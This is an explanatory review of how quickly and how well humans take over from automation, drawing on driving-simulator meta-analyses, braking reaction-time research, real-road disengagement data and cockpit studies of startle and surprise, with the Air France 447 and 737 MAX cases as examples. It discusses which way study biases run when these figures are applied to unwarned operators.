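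The two methods give the same direction for every effect they both cover, but not always the same size. A sound saves 1.41 seconds over a purely visual request in the direct comparisons and about a third as much in the model. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, drivers talking on a phone were only 0.24 seconds faster with a sound (2.32 seconds) than with a visual request (2.56 seconds). The benefit probably depends on where drivers are looking, because someone absorbed in a tablet could miss a visual request for a long time, while someone facing forward would see it at once.

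Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people are slower in simple reaction tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may drive more cautiously and so take over sooner than they need to. They may also get less absorbed in other tasks.

Practice matters more. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the published means include drivers who had already taken over at least once. A driver facing a first request might need about a second longer. *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect of practice on real roads. Twenty people drove a car with simulated automation through rush-hour traffic near San Francisco, and they resumed control faster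 as they gained experience.

### What an average of averages leaves out

Zhang and colleagues calculated the 2.72 seconds by averaging 520 group averages, so it would be a mistake to read it as the time a typical driver needs. The standard deviation they report, 1.45 seconds, measures how much results vary between experimental conditions rather than between drivers.

In the experiment with the 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, about one driver in 20 would have taken more than 37 seconds, but the range that Zhang and colleagues report stops at 19.79 seconds because it covers only means.

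The overall average also depends on which situations researchers chose to study. They were mostly interested in emergencies, so 295 of the means come from highly urgent situations, where the average was 2.25 seconds. Another 114 come from moderately urgent situations, where it was 3.03 seconds, and only 83 come from situations with low urgency, where it was 3.95 seconds. If all three groups counted equally, the overall average would be 3.08 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to choose a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the slowest responses.

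### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Drivers with a larger time budget respond more slowly, but this does not mean they are less able to respond. Zhang and colleagues draw on Summala's distinction between a driver's ability to act quickly and their motivation to do so. When nothing is pressing, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control with no hazard approaching and no time pressure. Twenty-six people in a motorway simulator either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, the car covered half a mile during the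 slowest takeover. Drivers took longer, and their times varied more, when they had been reading.

*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier papers and found a mean takeover time of 2.96 seconds, with an average of 6.37 seconds between the takeover request and the critical event. Those figures come mainly from urgent situations. According to the university's account, Eriksson warns that a limit of about seven seconds, based on such experiments, could cause drivers to swerve or brake harshly during a routine takeover. These reactions may be justified to avoid a crash, but on a clear road they endanger other people.

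However, the short times from urgent experiments don't mean everyone can respond that fast. A driver who needs six seconds can't record a six-second takeover time if the car hits an obstacle after four. Because the reported means leave out people who never responded, part of the 1.35-second difference between small and large time budgets could come from excluding more slow drivers when the budget is small. Researchers could check this by reporting how many people failed to respond at each budget.

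Drivers given more time to take over also use little of the extra time before they respond. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, drivers with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds to make their first input. Drivers with 15 seconds responded about one second later than those with 3, which left them 11 more seconds to understand the situation and deal with it.

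### Why a fast takeover may not be a safe one

Takeover quality is how well a driver handles the car after taking over. Researchers may measure how hard the driver brakes or swerves, or how close the car comes to hitting something. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure or heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because drivers tend to respond fastest when they are about to crash.

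Takeover time can also fail to reflect differences that matter. Drivers tested by Clark and Feng took over in 2.07 seconds with a 4.5-second time budget and 1.91 seconds with a 7.5-second one. Despite this small difference, Clark and Feng recommended the longer budget.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure takeover quality. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature, some of which conflict. One common indicator is the minimum time-to-collision. Time-to-collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed. Gold and colleagues took a long minimum as a sign of a good takeover. Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve a long minimum by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and feels unnatural.

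The German experiment gives some reason for optimism about how well people drive after taking over. When something critical happened right after the request, drivers who had been using the automation braked as promptly as manual drivers and kept similar distances from the car ahead. The most distracted drivers also drove somewhat more slowly afterward. Some collisions and near misses occurred, but manual drivers had them to a similar extent. However, with only 60 people in four groups, the experiment could not have detected a small increase in rare crashes.

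### How real takeovers unfold

In many real Level 2 takeovers, drivers step in because they dislike what the car is doing. There is no takeover request, as there is in simulator experiments, from which to measure their response time. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, instead timed events from the moment the automation switched off. They collected 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers, each covering the 10 seconds before and after that moment. They reviewed the recordings by hand and kept 6,206 in which the driver continued in the lane or behind another car, excluding planned actions such as turning off the road or stopping at a red light.

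In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the automation was still on. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so the driver's own input probably switched the automation off in most cases. These drivers had noticed a problem and decided to act before the timing starts.

Wang and Zhou then examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds afterward than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. They counted a conflict as over once, for at least a second, the car had stopped gaining or time-to-collision had returned to its earlier level. Half the conflicts ended within an estimated 2.1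 seconds, but about a quarter lasted more than five.

A formula shows why the danger can grow after the driver has started to respond:

rate of change of time-to-collision = −1 + s·b/c²

Here s is the gap between the cars, c is the speed at which it is closing, and b is how much harder the following car is braking than the one ahead. If the gap is 30 meters and is closing at 5 meters per second, the time-to-collision is 6 seconds. If neither car is braking, b is zero and time-to-collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s, which is 0.83 m/s² in this example, so it keeps falling until the brakes take effect.

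Drivers tend to step in when things are already getting worse, so the 78.5 percent figure does not show that taking over made these situations more dangerous. If time-to-collision is falling when the driver takes over, it will fall further unless the brakes take effect at once. It may fall even when the driver is braking hard enough to prevent a collision. In the example, steady braking at 0.6 m/s² would prevent a collision with about 9 meters to spare, but time-to-collision would first dip to about 5.5 seconds. Nobody knows what would have happened in the real cases if the automation had stayed on. In the recordings, a driver's first input often comes before the most dangerous moment, so a study that stops timing at the first input would miss that moment.

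Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that in 43 percent, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 40 percent of these approaches, time-to-collision dropped below two seconds after the takeover.

Wang and Zhou also studied what prompts drivers to take over. They modeled how people brake after a takeover and used the model to predict how a human would have driven in the seconds before it. They then compared the automated car with this prediction, using closing speed divided by the gap, the inverse of time-to-collision. For every 0.01 per second by which the car's value exceeded the predicted one, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20 percent. Drivers therefore seem more likely to intervene when the automation brakes less than they would. But adding this measure improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, so other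 things must matter too.

These recordings include only takeovers, so they leave out drivers who should have taken over but did not. The simulator studies have a similar gap. Some of the data also came from volunteers who had installed special driving software and may pay more attention to their cars than most people do.

### Fitting the time budget to the driver

Car designers often give every driver the same time budget, and seven seconds is a common choice in research. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed budget can suit every driver and situation. Recommendations in the studies they compare range from 5 to 15 seconds. Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

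Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive budget, which the car would calculate before each request:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver extra time to handle the situation after the first input and covers errors in the prediction. To predict takeover time, the car could use data on traffic, the state of its own systems, and whether the driver's hands and feet are in position. Liang and colleagues consider these data sources well tested. The evidence is less mature for cameras that track the driver's gaze and wearable sensors that measure heart rate.

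To gauge how large the buffer should be, Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover times in ten studies from the budgets those studies recommended. The mean buffer was 6.00 seconds, more than twice the mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This figure depends on which budgets researchers tested. Of the nine studies in their comparison that tested more than one budget, six recommended the longest one they tested. Some of them might have recommended a longer one if they had tested it.

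The buffer has to cover a lot of variation between drivers. Li and colleagues found that drivers needed at least four seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a preset rate. Suppose a car predicts a takeover time of 3.5 seconds, the average for dense traffic in Körber's experiment, and adds a four-second buffer. By the lognormal estimate for that experiment, about 6 percent of drivers would take more than 5.5 seconds and have less than two seconds left. With a six-second buffer, a driver at the 99th percentile, who takes 7.1 seconds, would have 2.4 seconds left, which is still less than the four-second minimum. A car that predicts only the average will therefore leave some drivers with too little time.

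According to Liang and colleagues, making every time budget very long would not solve the problem either. They describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, level off, and then slowly get worse. At first, more time helps drivers understand the situation and respond smoothly. Beyond a certain point, it adds little safety and makes the takeover inefficient, and drivers may lose focus or doubt that the request is real.

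This curve is a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested. The predicted decline depends on counting comfort and efficiency as well as safety, because Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high when budgets are too long. Preferences differ too, and in a study by Yin and Pan, elderly drivers preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one. Liang and colleagues propose testing the curve in simulators, with budgets from very short to excessively long and a combined score for safety and comfort.

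An adaptive system can give drivers more time only if it detects the problem early enough. At 120 km/h, a 15-second warning requires the car to identify a problem 500 meters ahead. It can do this for a motorway exit on its map, but probably not for a vehicle that suddenly swerves into its lane. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, so that cars detect problems sooner. For hazards that still appear too late, the car would have to brake by itself, and Kuehn and colleagues want such assistance to stay available after the driver has taken over.

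## Expected tests, surprise events and what response-time studies predict

Volunteers in a takeover experiment usually know that the car will hand control back to them at some point. An operator on an ordinary shift may go months without a serious alert and has no reason to expect one on a given day. The volunteers' response times therefore predict the operator's only if expecting an alert has little effect on response time. Researchers have studied the effect of expectation on braking for decades and found that it is large.

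### How much expectation changes braking

Marc Green's 2000 review of braking studies is still the usual source for typical times. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, call it influential but disagree with it. Green found that drivers who knew when and where a signal would appear took 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to detect it and move a foot to the brake. They took about 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as an object suddenly moving into their path.

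Surprise therefore roughly doubles response time. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* explains why this matters to highway engineers, who must ensure that drivers can see far enough ahead to react and then brake to a stop. At 70 mph, the difference between Green's expected and surprise times adds about 80 feet to the distance traveled before braking.

Heikki Summala replied the same year. He agreed with Green that no single braking time fits all situations, but thought Green's three figures were also too general because they ignored urgency. When drivers were close to the stop line as a traffic light turned yellow, their median response was under 1.0 second, compared with Green's figure of 1.25. Unalerted drivers on real roads who met an obstacle about four seconds ahead braked after 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average, depending on the site, compared with Green's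 1.5.

Later evidence supports Summala. Engström and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which the car ahead braked. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the cars when the lead car braked explained 88 percent of the variance. Green himself has since pointed out the limits of fixed figures.

### Why the clock is hard to start in real events

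An experimenter can tell people to brake when a light comes on and start timing at that moment. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no such moment. When two cars approach a red light, the driver behind expects the brake lights ahead and may already be slowing down, so timing a response from those lights makes little sense. A driver who sees a tollbooth in the distance has no reason to brake yet. When a car on a side road fails to yield, it may have been visible for many seconds before anything was wrong.

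Green's website, Visual Expert, describes two conventions for timing a driver's response. The clock can start when the driver could first have seen the object or when the driver did see it. The choice can change the result by seconds, as in the Tempe crash.

The second convention requires researchers to find out when the driver first saw the object. In a well-known 1986 study of unexpected obstacles, Olson and Sivak took drivers back to the scene and asked where they had first seen the obstacle. By then the drivers knew it was there, so part of the measurement came from an expected event. They may have placed the first sighting too early, which would make the measured response time too long.

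Surprising people also takes a lot of effort, because it works only once per person. In *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, for example, participants drove their own cars on real roads for a long time before the braking incident, so that they would relax and stop expecting anything unusual.

### Response as accumulated surprise

Engström and colleagues at the self-driving car company Waymo measure response time from the moment events first contradict what the driver expects. In their framework, a driver starts with a belief about what will happen next, such as that the car ahead will keep moving. The driver checks this belief against evidence, mainly brake lights and looming, which is how fast the car ahead grows in the driver's field of view. When the evidence doesn't fit, the driver gradually shifts toward believing that the car ahead is braking, and acts once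 that belief passes a threshold. A low threshold makes drivers respond quickly but sometimes brake unnecessarily. Drivers with a high threshold may respond too late.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a driver puts the odds that the car ahead is braking at 1 to 99, and will brake once they reach 19 to 1. If the car ahead brakes hard, each tenth of a second of looming might triple the odds, so the driver reaches the threshold after seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. If it brakes gently and each step multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the driver needs 19 steps, or 1.9 seconds. If it brakes hard but the driver started at even odds, three steps are enough, or 0.3 seconds. These times exclude moving the foot to the brake. The same process thus produces both Green's effect of expectation and Summala's effect of urgency.

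Engström and colleagues used a simpler version of the idea for real crashes. Two people watched video of each event and marked the first surprising evidence, which was often a brake light. Brake lights counted as surprising on an open freeway but not in front of a visible queue. They then marked when the danger had become clear, defined as looming of 0.05 radians per second. A car 1.8 meters wide reaches that rate about 19 meters ahead if the gap is closing at 10 meters per second. The interval between the two marks is the ramp-up time.

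The videos came from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 people in their daily driving. Engström and colleagues analyzed 36 rear-end crashes and near crashes and fitted a straight line:

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The predicted response time is 0.63 seconds if the danger is clear at once and 1.57 seconds if the ramp-up time is two seconds. The correlation was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in response time between events.

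They also tested the line on four earlier simulator experiments, using only the first, truly surprising event for each participant:

| Participants | Time gap when the car ahead braked | Ramp-up time | Average response | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 car drivers | 1.3 s | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 20 car drivers | 1.5 s | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 48 truck drivers | 1.5 s | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
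| 8 car drivers | 2.5 s | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

Green's 1.25 seconds is close to the first average but far too short for the other three. The line explained 62 percent of the variance in the four averages, even though three of the experiments had longer ramp-up times than any event used to fit the line. However, four averages is a small sample, and the prediction for the slowest group was 0.8 seconds too short.

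The fit to the 36 real events may look better than it is. Response time and ramp-up time both start at the first mark, so if the reviewers put that mark too early, both intervals become longer and the correlation rises. The reviewers also knew that each video led to a crash or near crash when they judged what a driver would have found surprising.

The model covers only attentive drivers, so it gives a best case for an operator who may be looking elsewhere. Engström and colleagues started with 60 events and excluded 14 in which the driver had looked away, one with a drowsy driver and five in which the driver did not respond. These exclusions suit their purpose of setting a human standard for judging automated cars. Waymo (2022) argues that traditional methods predict responses that are too slow in fast-developing situations and too fast in slow ones. Since the company has an interest in how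 its cars compare with people, an independent test of the model would be useful.

### Which way the biases run

Most features of response-time experiments make people look faster than an unwarned operator would be:

| Feature of the study | Likely error when predicting an unwarned operator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants know a test is coming | Too short | They are watching for the signal and have a response ready |
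| The same event is repeated | Too short | Only the first event is a surprise, and drivers are about a second faster at their second takeover |
| Instructions to respond as fast as possible | Too short | People skip checks they would otherwise make |
| A hazard is visible before the alert | Too short | The hazard acts as an early warning |
| Participants are trained or unusually keen | Usually too short | They pay more attention than most users |
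| People who never respond are left out | Too short | The slowest cases disappear |
| Nobody is in real danger | Either way | People have less reason to hurry, but also less reason to check before acting |
| Only the mean is reported | Hides slow responses | The distribution has a long tail |

Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) found in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* that some experiments described as giving no advance warning had roadworks or a closed lane in view, which probably made drivers more attentive.

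The effect of real danger is less clear. In an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, listed in the same review, drivers took 3.08 seconds to complete a takeover in a real Tesla and 4.56 seconds in a simulator, so the simulator times were too long if anything. Tests in real cars can also produce times that are too short. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a study in which drivers of test vehicles braked after 0.82 seconds, while people in their own cars took about 0.27 seconds longer.

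When most of the biases favor the participants, their failures are more informative than their successes. Favaro and colleagues put 40 people in a driving simulator, required them to monitor the road and told them that the automation might disengage. The automation disengaged as the car entered an S-curve. Half said afterward that they had not seen the visual warning. The car drifted out of its lane in 69 percent of cases, yet all but one driver described their takeover as successful. Drivers who did not know that the automation might disengage would be unlikely to do better on the same curve. The result also suggests that researchers should not rely on people's own accounts of how well they responded.

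### Why California's test drivers were so fast

The largest collection of response times from real roads suggests that drivers respond faster there than in experiments. We would expect the opposite if experiments made people look fast. The times come from California, which requires companies that test automated cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), early versions of the report also had to state how long the driver took to resume control.

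Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analyzed the California data from 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, the analysis covered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with mean times for each manufacturer ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found across mostly simulated takeovers.

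The overall mean of 1.14 seconds is a poor guide to the slowest manufacturer's results. The four manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so the faster ones must have supplied most of the cases, and the slowest at most about 14 percent.

Liang and colleagues take the gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds as a sign that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results. But the drivers also differed. Many of the simulator participants were reading, playing games or holding a phone when the request came, whereas the California drivers' job was to watch the car. Dixit and colleagues, who studied the first year of reports, describe Google's rigorous training program, in which drivers had to prove themselves in hard conditions, including simulated rain. Test drivers were constantly alert and were told to take over whenever they felt it necessary.

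The drivers' response times look like those of people who are ready to act. On city streets the most common time was about 0.37 seconds, not much longer than people need to press a button in a simple reaction test. A driver could hardly respond that quickly without having their hands close to the wheel.

The definition may lower the figure further. California's rule measures the time from when the driver "was alerted of the technology failure". Dixit and colleagues conclude that this leaves out the time taken to perceive the warning, which is true if "alerted" means that the driver had noticed it, but not if it means that the warning had sounded. Companies timed the responses themselves and may have read the rule differently. Several gave only an upper limit, such as "less than 1 second", which Dixit and colleagues could not use.

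Even these drivers were sometimes slow. Google reported 165 system failures with a mean response time of 0.83 seconds (SD 0.53), and Mercedes-Benz reported 487 with a mean of 0.84 seconds (SD 0.90). Despite the similar means, if the times are lognormal, the 99th percentile is about 2.7 seconds for Google and 4.4 for Mercedes-Benz. The Uber operator in Tempe, whose job was also to watch the car, had taken three seconds to respond to a disengagement.

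Dixit and colleagues also found that response times rose as the cars covered more miles, and they suggest this happened because drivers had come to trust the technology. If they are right, people who own a reliable automated car for years will respond more slowly than the test drivers did. But other things changed over the same months, including the cars, so the trend is weak evidence that trust slowed the drivers' responses.

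The California figures are therefore a fair guide to how quickly trained people respond when they are watching closely and have one simple thing to do. We can infer little from them about a commuter reading the news, even though they come from real roads.

### Carrying a figure to another setting

Before applying a study's response time to a new setting, a designer should check that timing started and stopped at the events that matter there. The study conditions and the new setting also need to match in five respects.

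The first factor is whether people expect the alert. For an alert that an operator may see once a year, only results from people who did not know it was coming are a close match, which usually means the first trial of an experiment. Doubling a warned group's time may not be enough to correct for surprise. Surprise roughly doubles braking time, but a surprised driver still knows to brake, and someone who has to diagnose a fault could take far more than twice as long. Experiments that compare pilots with and without warning are a better guide to such cases.

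The urgency also has to match, including how quickly the evidence builds up. The Waymo line would predict a response time of about 29 seconds for a danger that takes a minute to become clear, but nobody has tested it on anything that slow. An operator watching a tank fill over half an hour is under less pressure to decide than a driver closing on another car, and may respond much later than braking studies suggest.

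The people tested in a study should have training similar to that of the operators whose response times it is used to predict, and equally recent. Response times from professionals who practice takeovers every week do not apply to staff who read the procedure once. Times from students may be too long for experienced controllers who already know the situation.

Workload includes a person's other tasks and how long they have been working. The automated drives in the study by Favaro and colleagues lasted at most 30 minutes, so the results cannot show how people respond in the seventh hour of a night shift.

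Task complexity probably causes the largest errors. A security analyst may need minutes to decide whether to disconnect a server, and a designer can't estimate that time by adjusting a braking time. The designer needs a study in which people made a similar decision from similar information.

A figure that fails some of these checks can still be useful if it is clear whether the figure is too high or too low. Suppose alert, trained volunteers who expect a signal take two seconds on average to respond. A plan that gives an unwarned operator one second will almost certainly fail. A plan that allows five seconds might work, but the designer would have to test it on unwarned operators and count those who never respond.

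## Startle, surprise and automation confusion in the cockpit

Airline pilots regularly practice emergencies in simulators, but they usually know that something is about to go wrong, and often what it will be. An unexpected event in flight can cause two separate reactions, startle and surprise, which can delay pilots' response or lead them to do the wrong thing. A remedy for one may not help with the other.

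### How startle differs from surprise

Startle is an involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang or a flash. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes a reflex that typically begins within 100 ms and makes people blink, raise their shoulders and bend their elbows. If the threat persists, a general stress response follows, with rapid breathing and a faster heartbeat.

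*Startle Effect Management* (2018), a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European aviation regulator, states that a mild startle reflex typically lasts less than a second and a strong one up to 1.5 seconds. The disruption to the person's task can last longer, from 0.1 to 3 seconds for simple tasks and up to 10 seconds for complex movements.

Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. Even the absence of a signal can cause it, as when a landing-gear light fails to come on. Surprise usually lasts longer than startle because the person has to reassess the situation, and a bigger mismatch takes longer to resolve. The two reactions often occur together, as when lightning strikes an aircraft. Startle can also occur without surprise, as when someone who knows a balloon is about to burst still jumps at the bang. NLR considers startle alone very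 rare in flight and surprise alone the most common case.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) explains surprise in terms of frames, mental structures that group related knowledge and procedures. Pilots interpret what they see through the active frame. For example, a pilot who thinks the aircraft is climbing normally may see nothing wrong with a raised nose, even if the aircraft is about to stall. When new information does not fit the frame, the pilot has to switch to another. This takes deliberate reasoning, which stress impairs. *Easy as ABC* (Piras, Landman and colleagues, 2023) adds that a pilot who fails to find a better frame may become more stressed, which makes the next attempt harder.

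This theory could explain why a warning does more than help people notice an event. Pilots who expect a stall can reason about it beforehand, so they already have the right frame when it happens. The theory also suggests that pilots can fail to recall a well-practiced procedure because it belongs to a frame that is not active. But nobody can observe a frame directly, so explanations based on frames can be circular, like those based on situation awareness.

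### When the automation causes the surprise

In 1997, Sarter, Woods and Billings described automation surprises as cases in which automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did. Modern autopilots have many modes, and a pilot who loses track of which one is active may misjudge what the aircraft will do next.

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation Surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that they each experienced an automation surprise about three times a year on average. Fewer than 10 percent of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. In an airline with 1,000 pilots, that would mean about 3,000 automation surprises a year and up to 300 undesired states. These figures depend on pilots' memories and exclude any surprises the pilots never noticed.

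Automation is only one source of surprise. NLR describes a review by Kochan, Breiter and Jentsch of 638 reports of surprising events in flight. The aircraft's position was a factor in 66 percent, air traffic control in 51 percent and automation in 15 percent. The reviewers judged that surprise had made matters worse in 72 percent of the accidents and 71 percent of the flights that ended normally, so these percentages alone do not show that surprise makes an accident more likely.

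### The same emergency with and without warning

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator handled expected and unexpected versions of the same emergencies. They used three that pilots routinely practice: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure during takeoff. When the emergencies came as they do in training, the pilots responded appropriately and similarly to one another. When they came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses were slower, less appropriate and more varied. Training had apparently prepared the pilots better for the familiar exercise than for an actual emergency. However, Landman and colleagues note that Casner and colleagues did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

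Landman and colleagues included such a check in their experiment. They gave 20 airline pilots a refresher on stall recovery, let them practice in a simulator and then put each through the same stall twice, once with warning and once without. Half had the surprise version first. The stall began with a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose upward.

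To create the surprise, the researchers told the pilots that the stall exercises were over and that a session on sensory illusions had begun. Just as the stall started, they asked each pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale near the throttle, away from the flight displays. On a scale from 0 to 10, pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 in this version and 1.4 in the other. Their startle ratings differed less, at 4.3 and 1.2.

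| Measure | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first significant control input | 2.02 s | 4.12 s |
| Pilots who disengaged the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who lowered and raised the nose by suitable amounts | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Pilots who used trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
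| Mean altitude lost | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

The average response time doubled in the surprise version, and surprise has roughly the same effect in braking studies. A lognormal estimate of the 95th percentile, based on the experiment's standard deviations (0.92 and 1.08 seconds), rises from 3.8 to 6.1 seconds. But some of the extra time was not due to surprise, because the pilots in the surprise version were looking away from the displays. The experiment cannot separate this delay from the time they needed to understand what was happening.

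The pilots' choice of action is more worrying than their delay. Lowering the nose is the essential step in recovering from a stall, and ten fewer pilots began with it when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. All the pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of altitude, though they were in a simulator and had practiced shortly before. Many missed steps even when they expected the stall, so they had not fully mastered the procedure. Landman and colleagues accept that complete mastery might protect pilots against surprise.

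### How much startle adds

In *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (Martin et al., 2016), pilots took longer to respond to an event when a startling stimulus came with it, according to Landman and colleagues' summary. The pilots did not have to respond to a surprising event, so the experiment provides little evidence about how pilots diagnose an unfamiliar problem under stress.

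Chen and colleagues tried to separate startle from surprise. They had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios alone in a simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Six scenarios contained an event, such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a blank flight display. During each scenario the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Slower clicks indicated that the event was taking more of their attention. Afterward the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been, from 1 to 5.

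Responses were 49 ms slower for each extra point on the startle rating, after allowing for differences between pilots and scenarios. Going from the lowest to the highest rating would add about 0.2 seconds. Surprise had no significant effect on response time, and neither reaction affected the accuracy of the answers.

What the pilots had to do about an event affected their performance more than how startling it was. The lightning strike was the most startling event, but pilots answered only 0.12 seconds more slowly than in a calm test on the runway, about the same as during a normal takeoff. During the engine failure, when they also had to keep the aircraft under control, they were 0.46 seconds slower and their accuracy fell by 30 percentage points.

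This does not show that surprise is harmless. The surprising events may have been too easy to understand, since a pilot whose main display goes blank sees at once what has failed and can turn to the backup. The button task also measured spare attention rather than how long pilots took to diagnose the problem. In the experiment by Landman and colleagues, surprise most clearly affected whether pilots chose the right action, which the button task did not measure.

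### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012. Two copilots were at the controls at 35,000 feet while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

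| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened | What the crew saw and heard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust | An alarm, and messages that the automation is off and some flight protections are lost, but none that the airspeed readings disagree |
| First few seconds | The copilot flying pulls the nose up and the aircraft begins to climb | A brief stall warning and a sharp drop in displayed airspeed |
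| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds | Unreliable airspeed readings |
| 46 s | The aircraft approaches 38,000 feet and begins to stall | A stall warning that continues for 54 seconds |
| About 1 min 40 s | The captain has just returned and the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The stall warning stops |
| The remaining minutes | The aircraft stays stalled, with the nose mostly raised | The stall warning comes and goes, and ground warnings sound near the end |
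| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea | |

The copilot who was flying made his first control input within seconds, so a study that timed only that input would have recorded a fast response. But he pulled the nose up, which was the wrong action. When the airspeed readings became reliable again after about a minute, the aircraft was already in or close to a stall. The crew then had a new problem to recognize, and they never worked out that the aircraft was stalling.

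The alerts made the diagnosis harder. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The stall warning worked only when the measured airspeed was at least 60 knots, so it stopped when the reading fell below that, even though the aircraft was more deeply stalled than before. When the pilot lowered the nose, the airspeed reading became valid and the warning started again, which made the correct action seem wrong.

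The BEA concluded that startle when the autopilot disconnected played a major part in the first wrong inputs. NLR assumes that continuing stress may then have led the pilot to pull back without realizing it, but nobody measured the crew's stress. The BEA also listed more ordinary reasons the crew might have failed to act on the stall warning. They had rarely heard it in training, may have dismissed the first brief warnings as false, and may have mistaken the shaking of the stall for a sign of flying too fast. Neither copilot had practiced handling unreliable airspeed by hand at high altitude.

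In similar events the BEA reviewed, other crews rarely carried out the official procedure for unreliable airspeed either. They came through safely, which suggests that small, cautious inputs would have given this crew time too.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second assumption

The Air France crew had to diagnose a rare fault with poor information. The safety case for the Boeing 737 MAX relied on pilots doing something similar within seconds. Boeing had added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killing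 346 people.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it promptly. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance allowed four seconds for such a response. It also found that in 2012, a Boeing test pilot using an earlier version of MCAS in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing knew of this result but did not share it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

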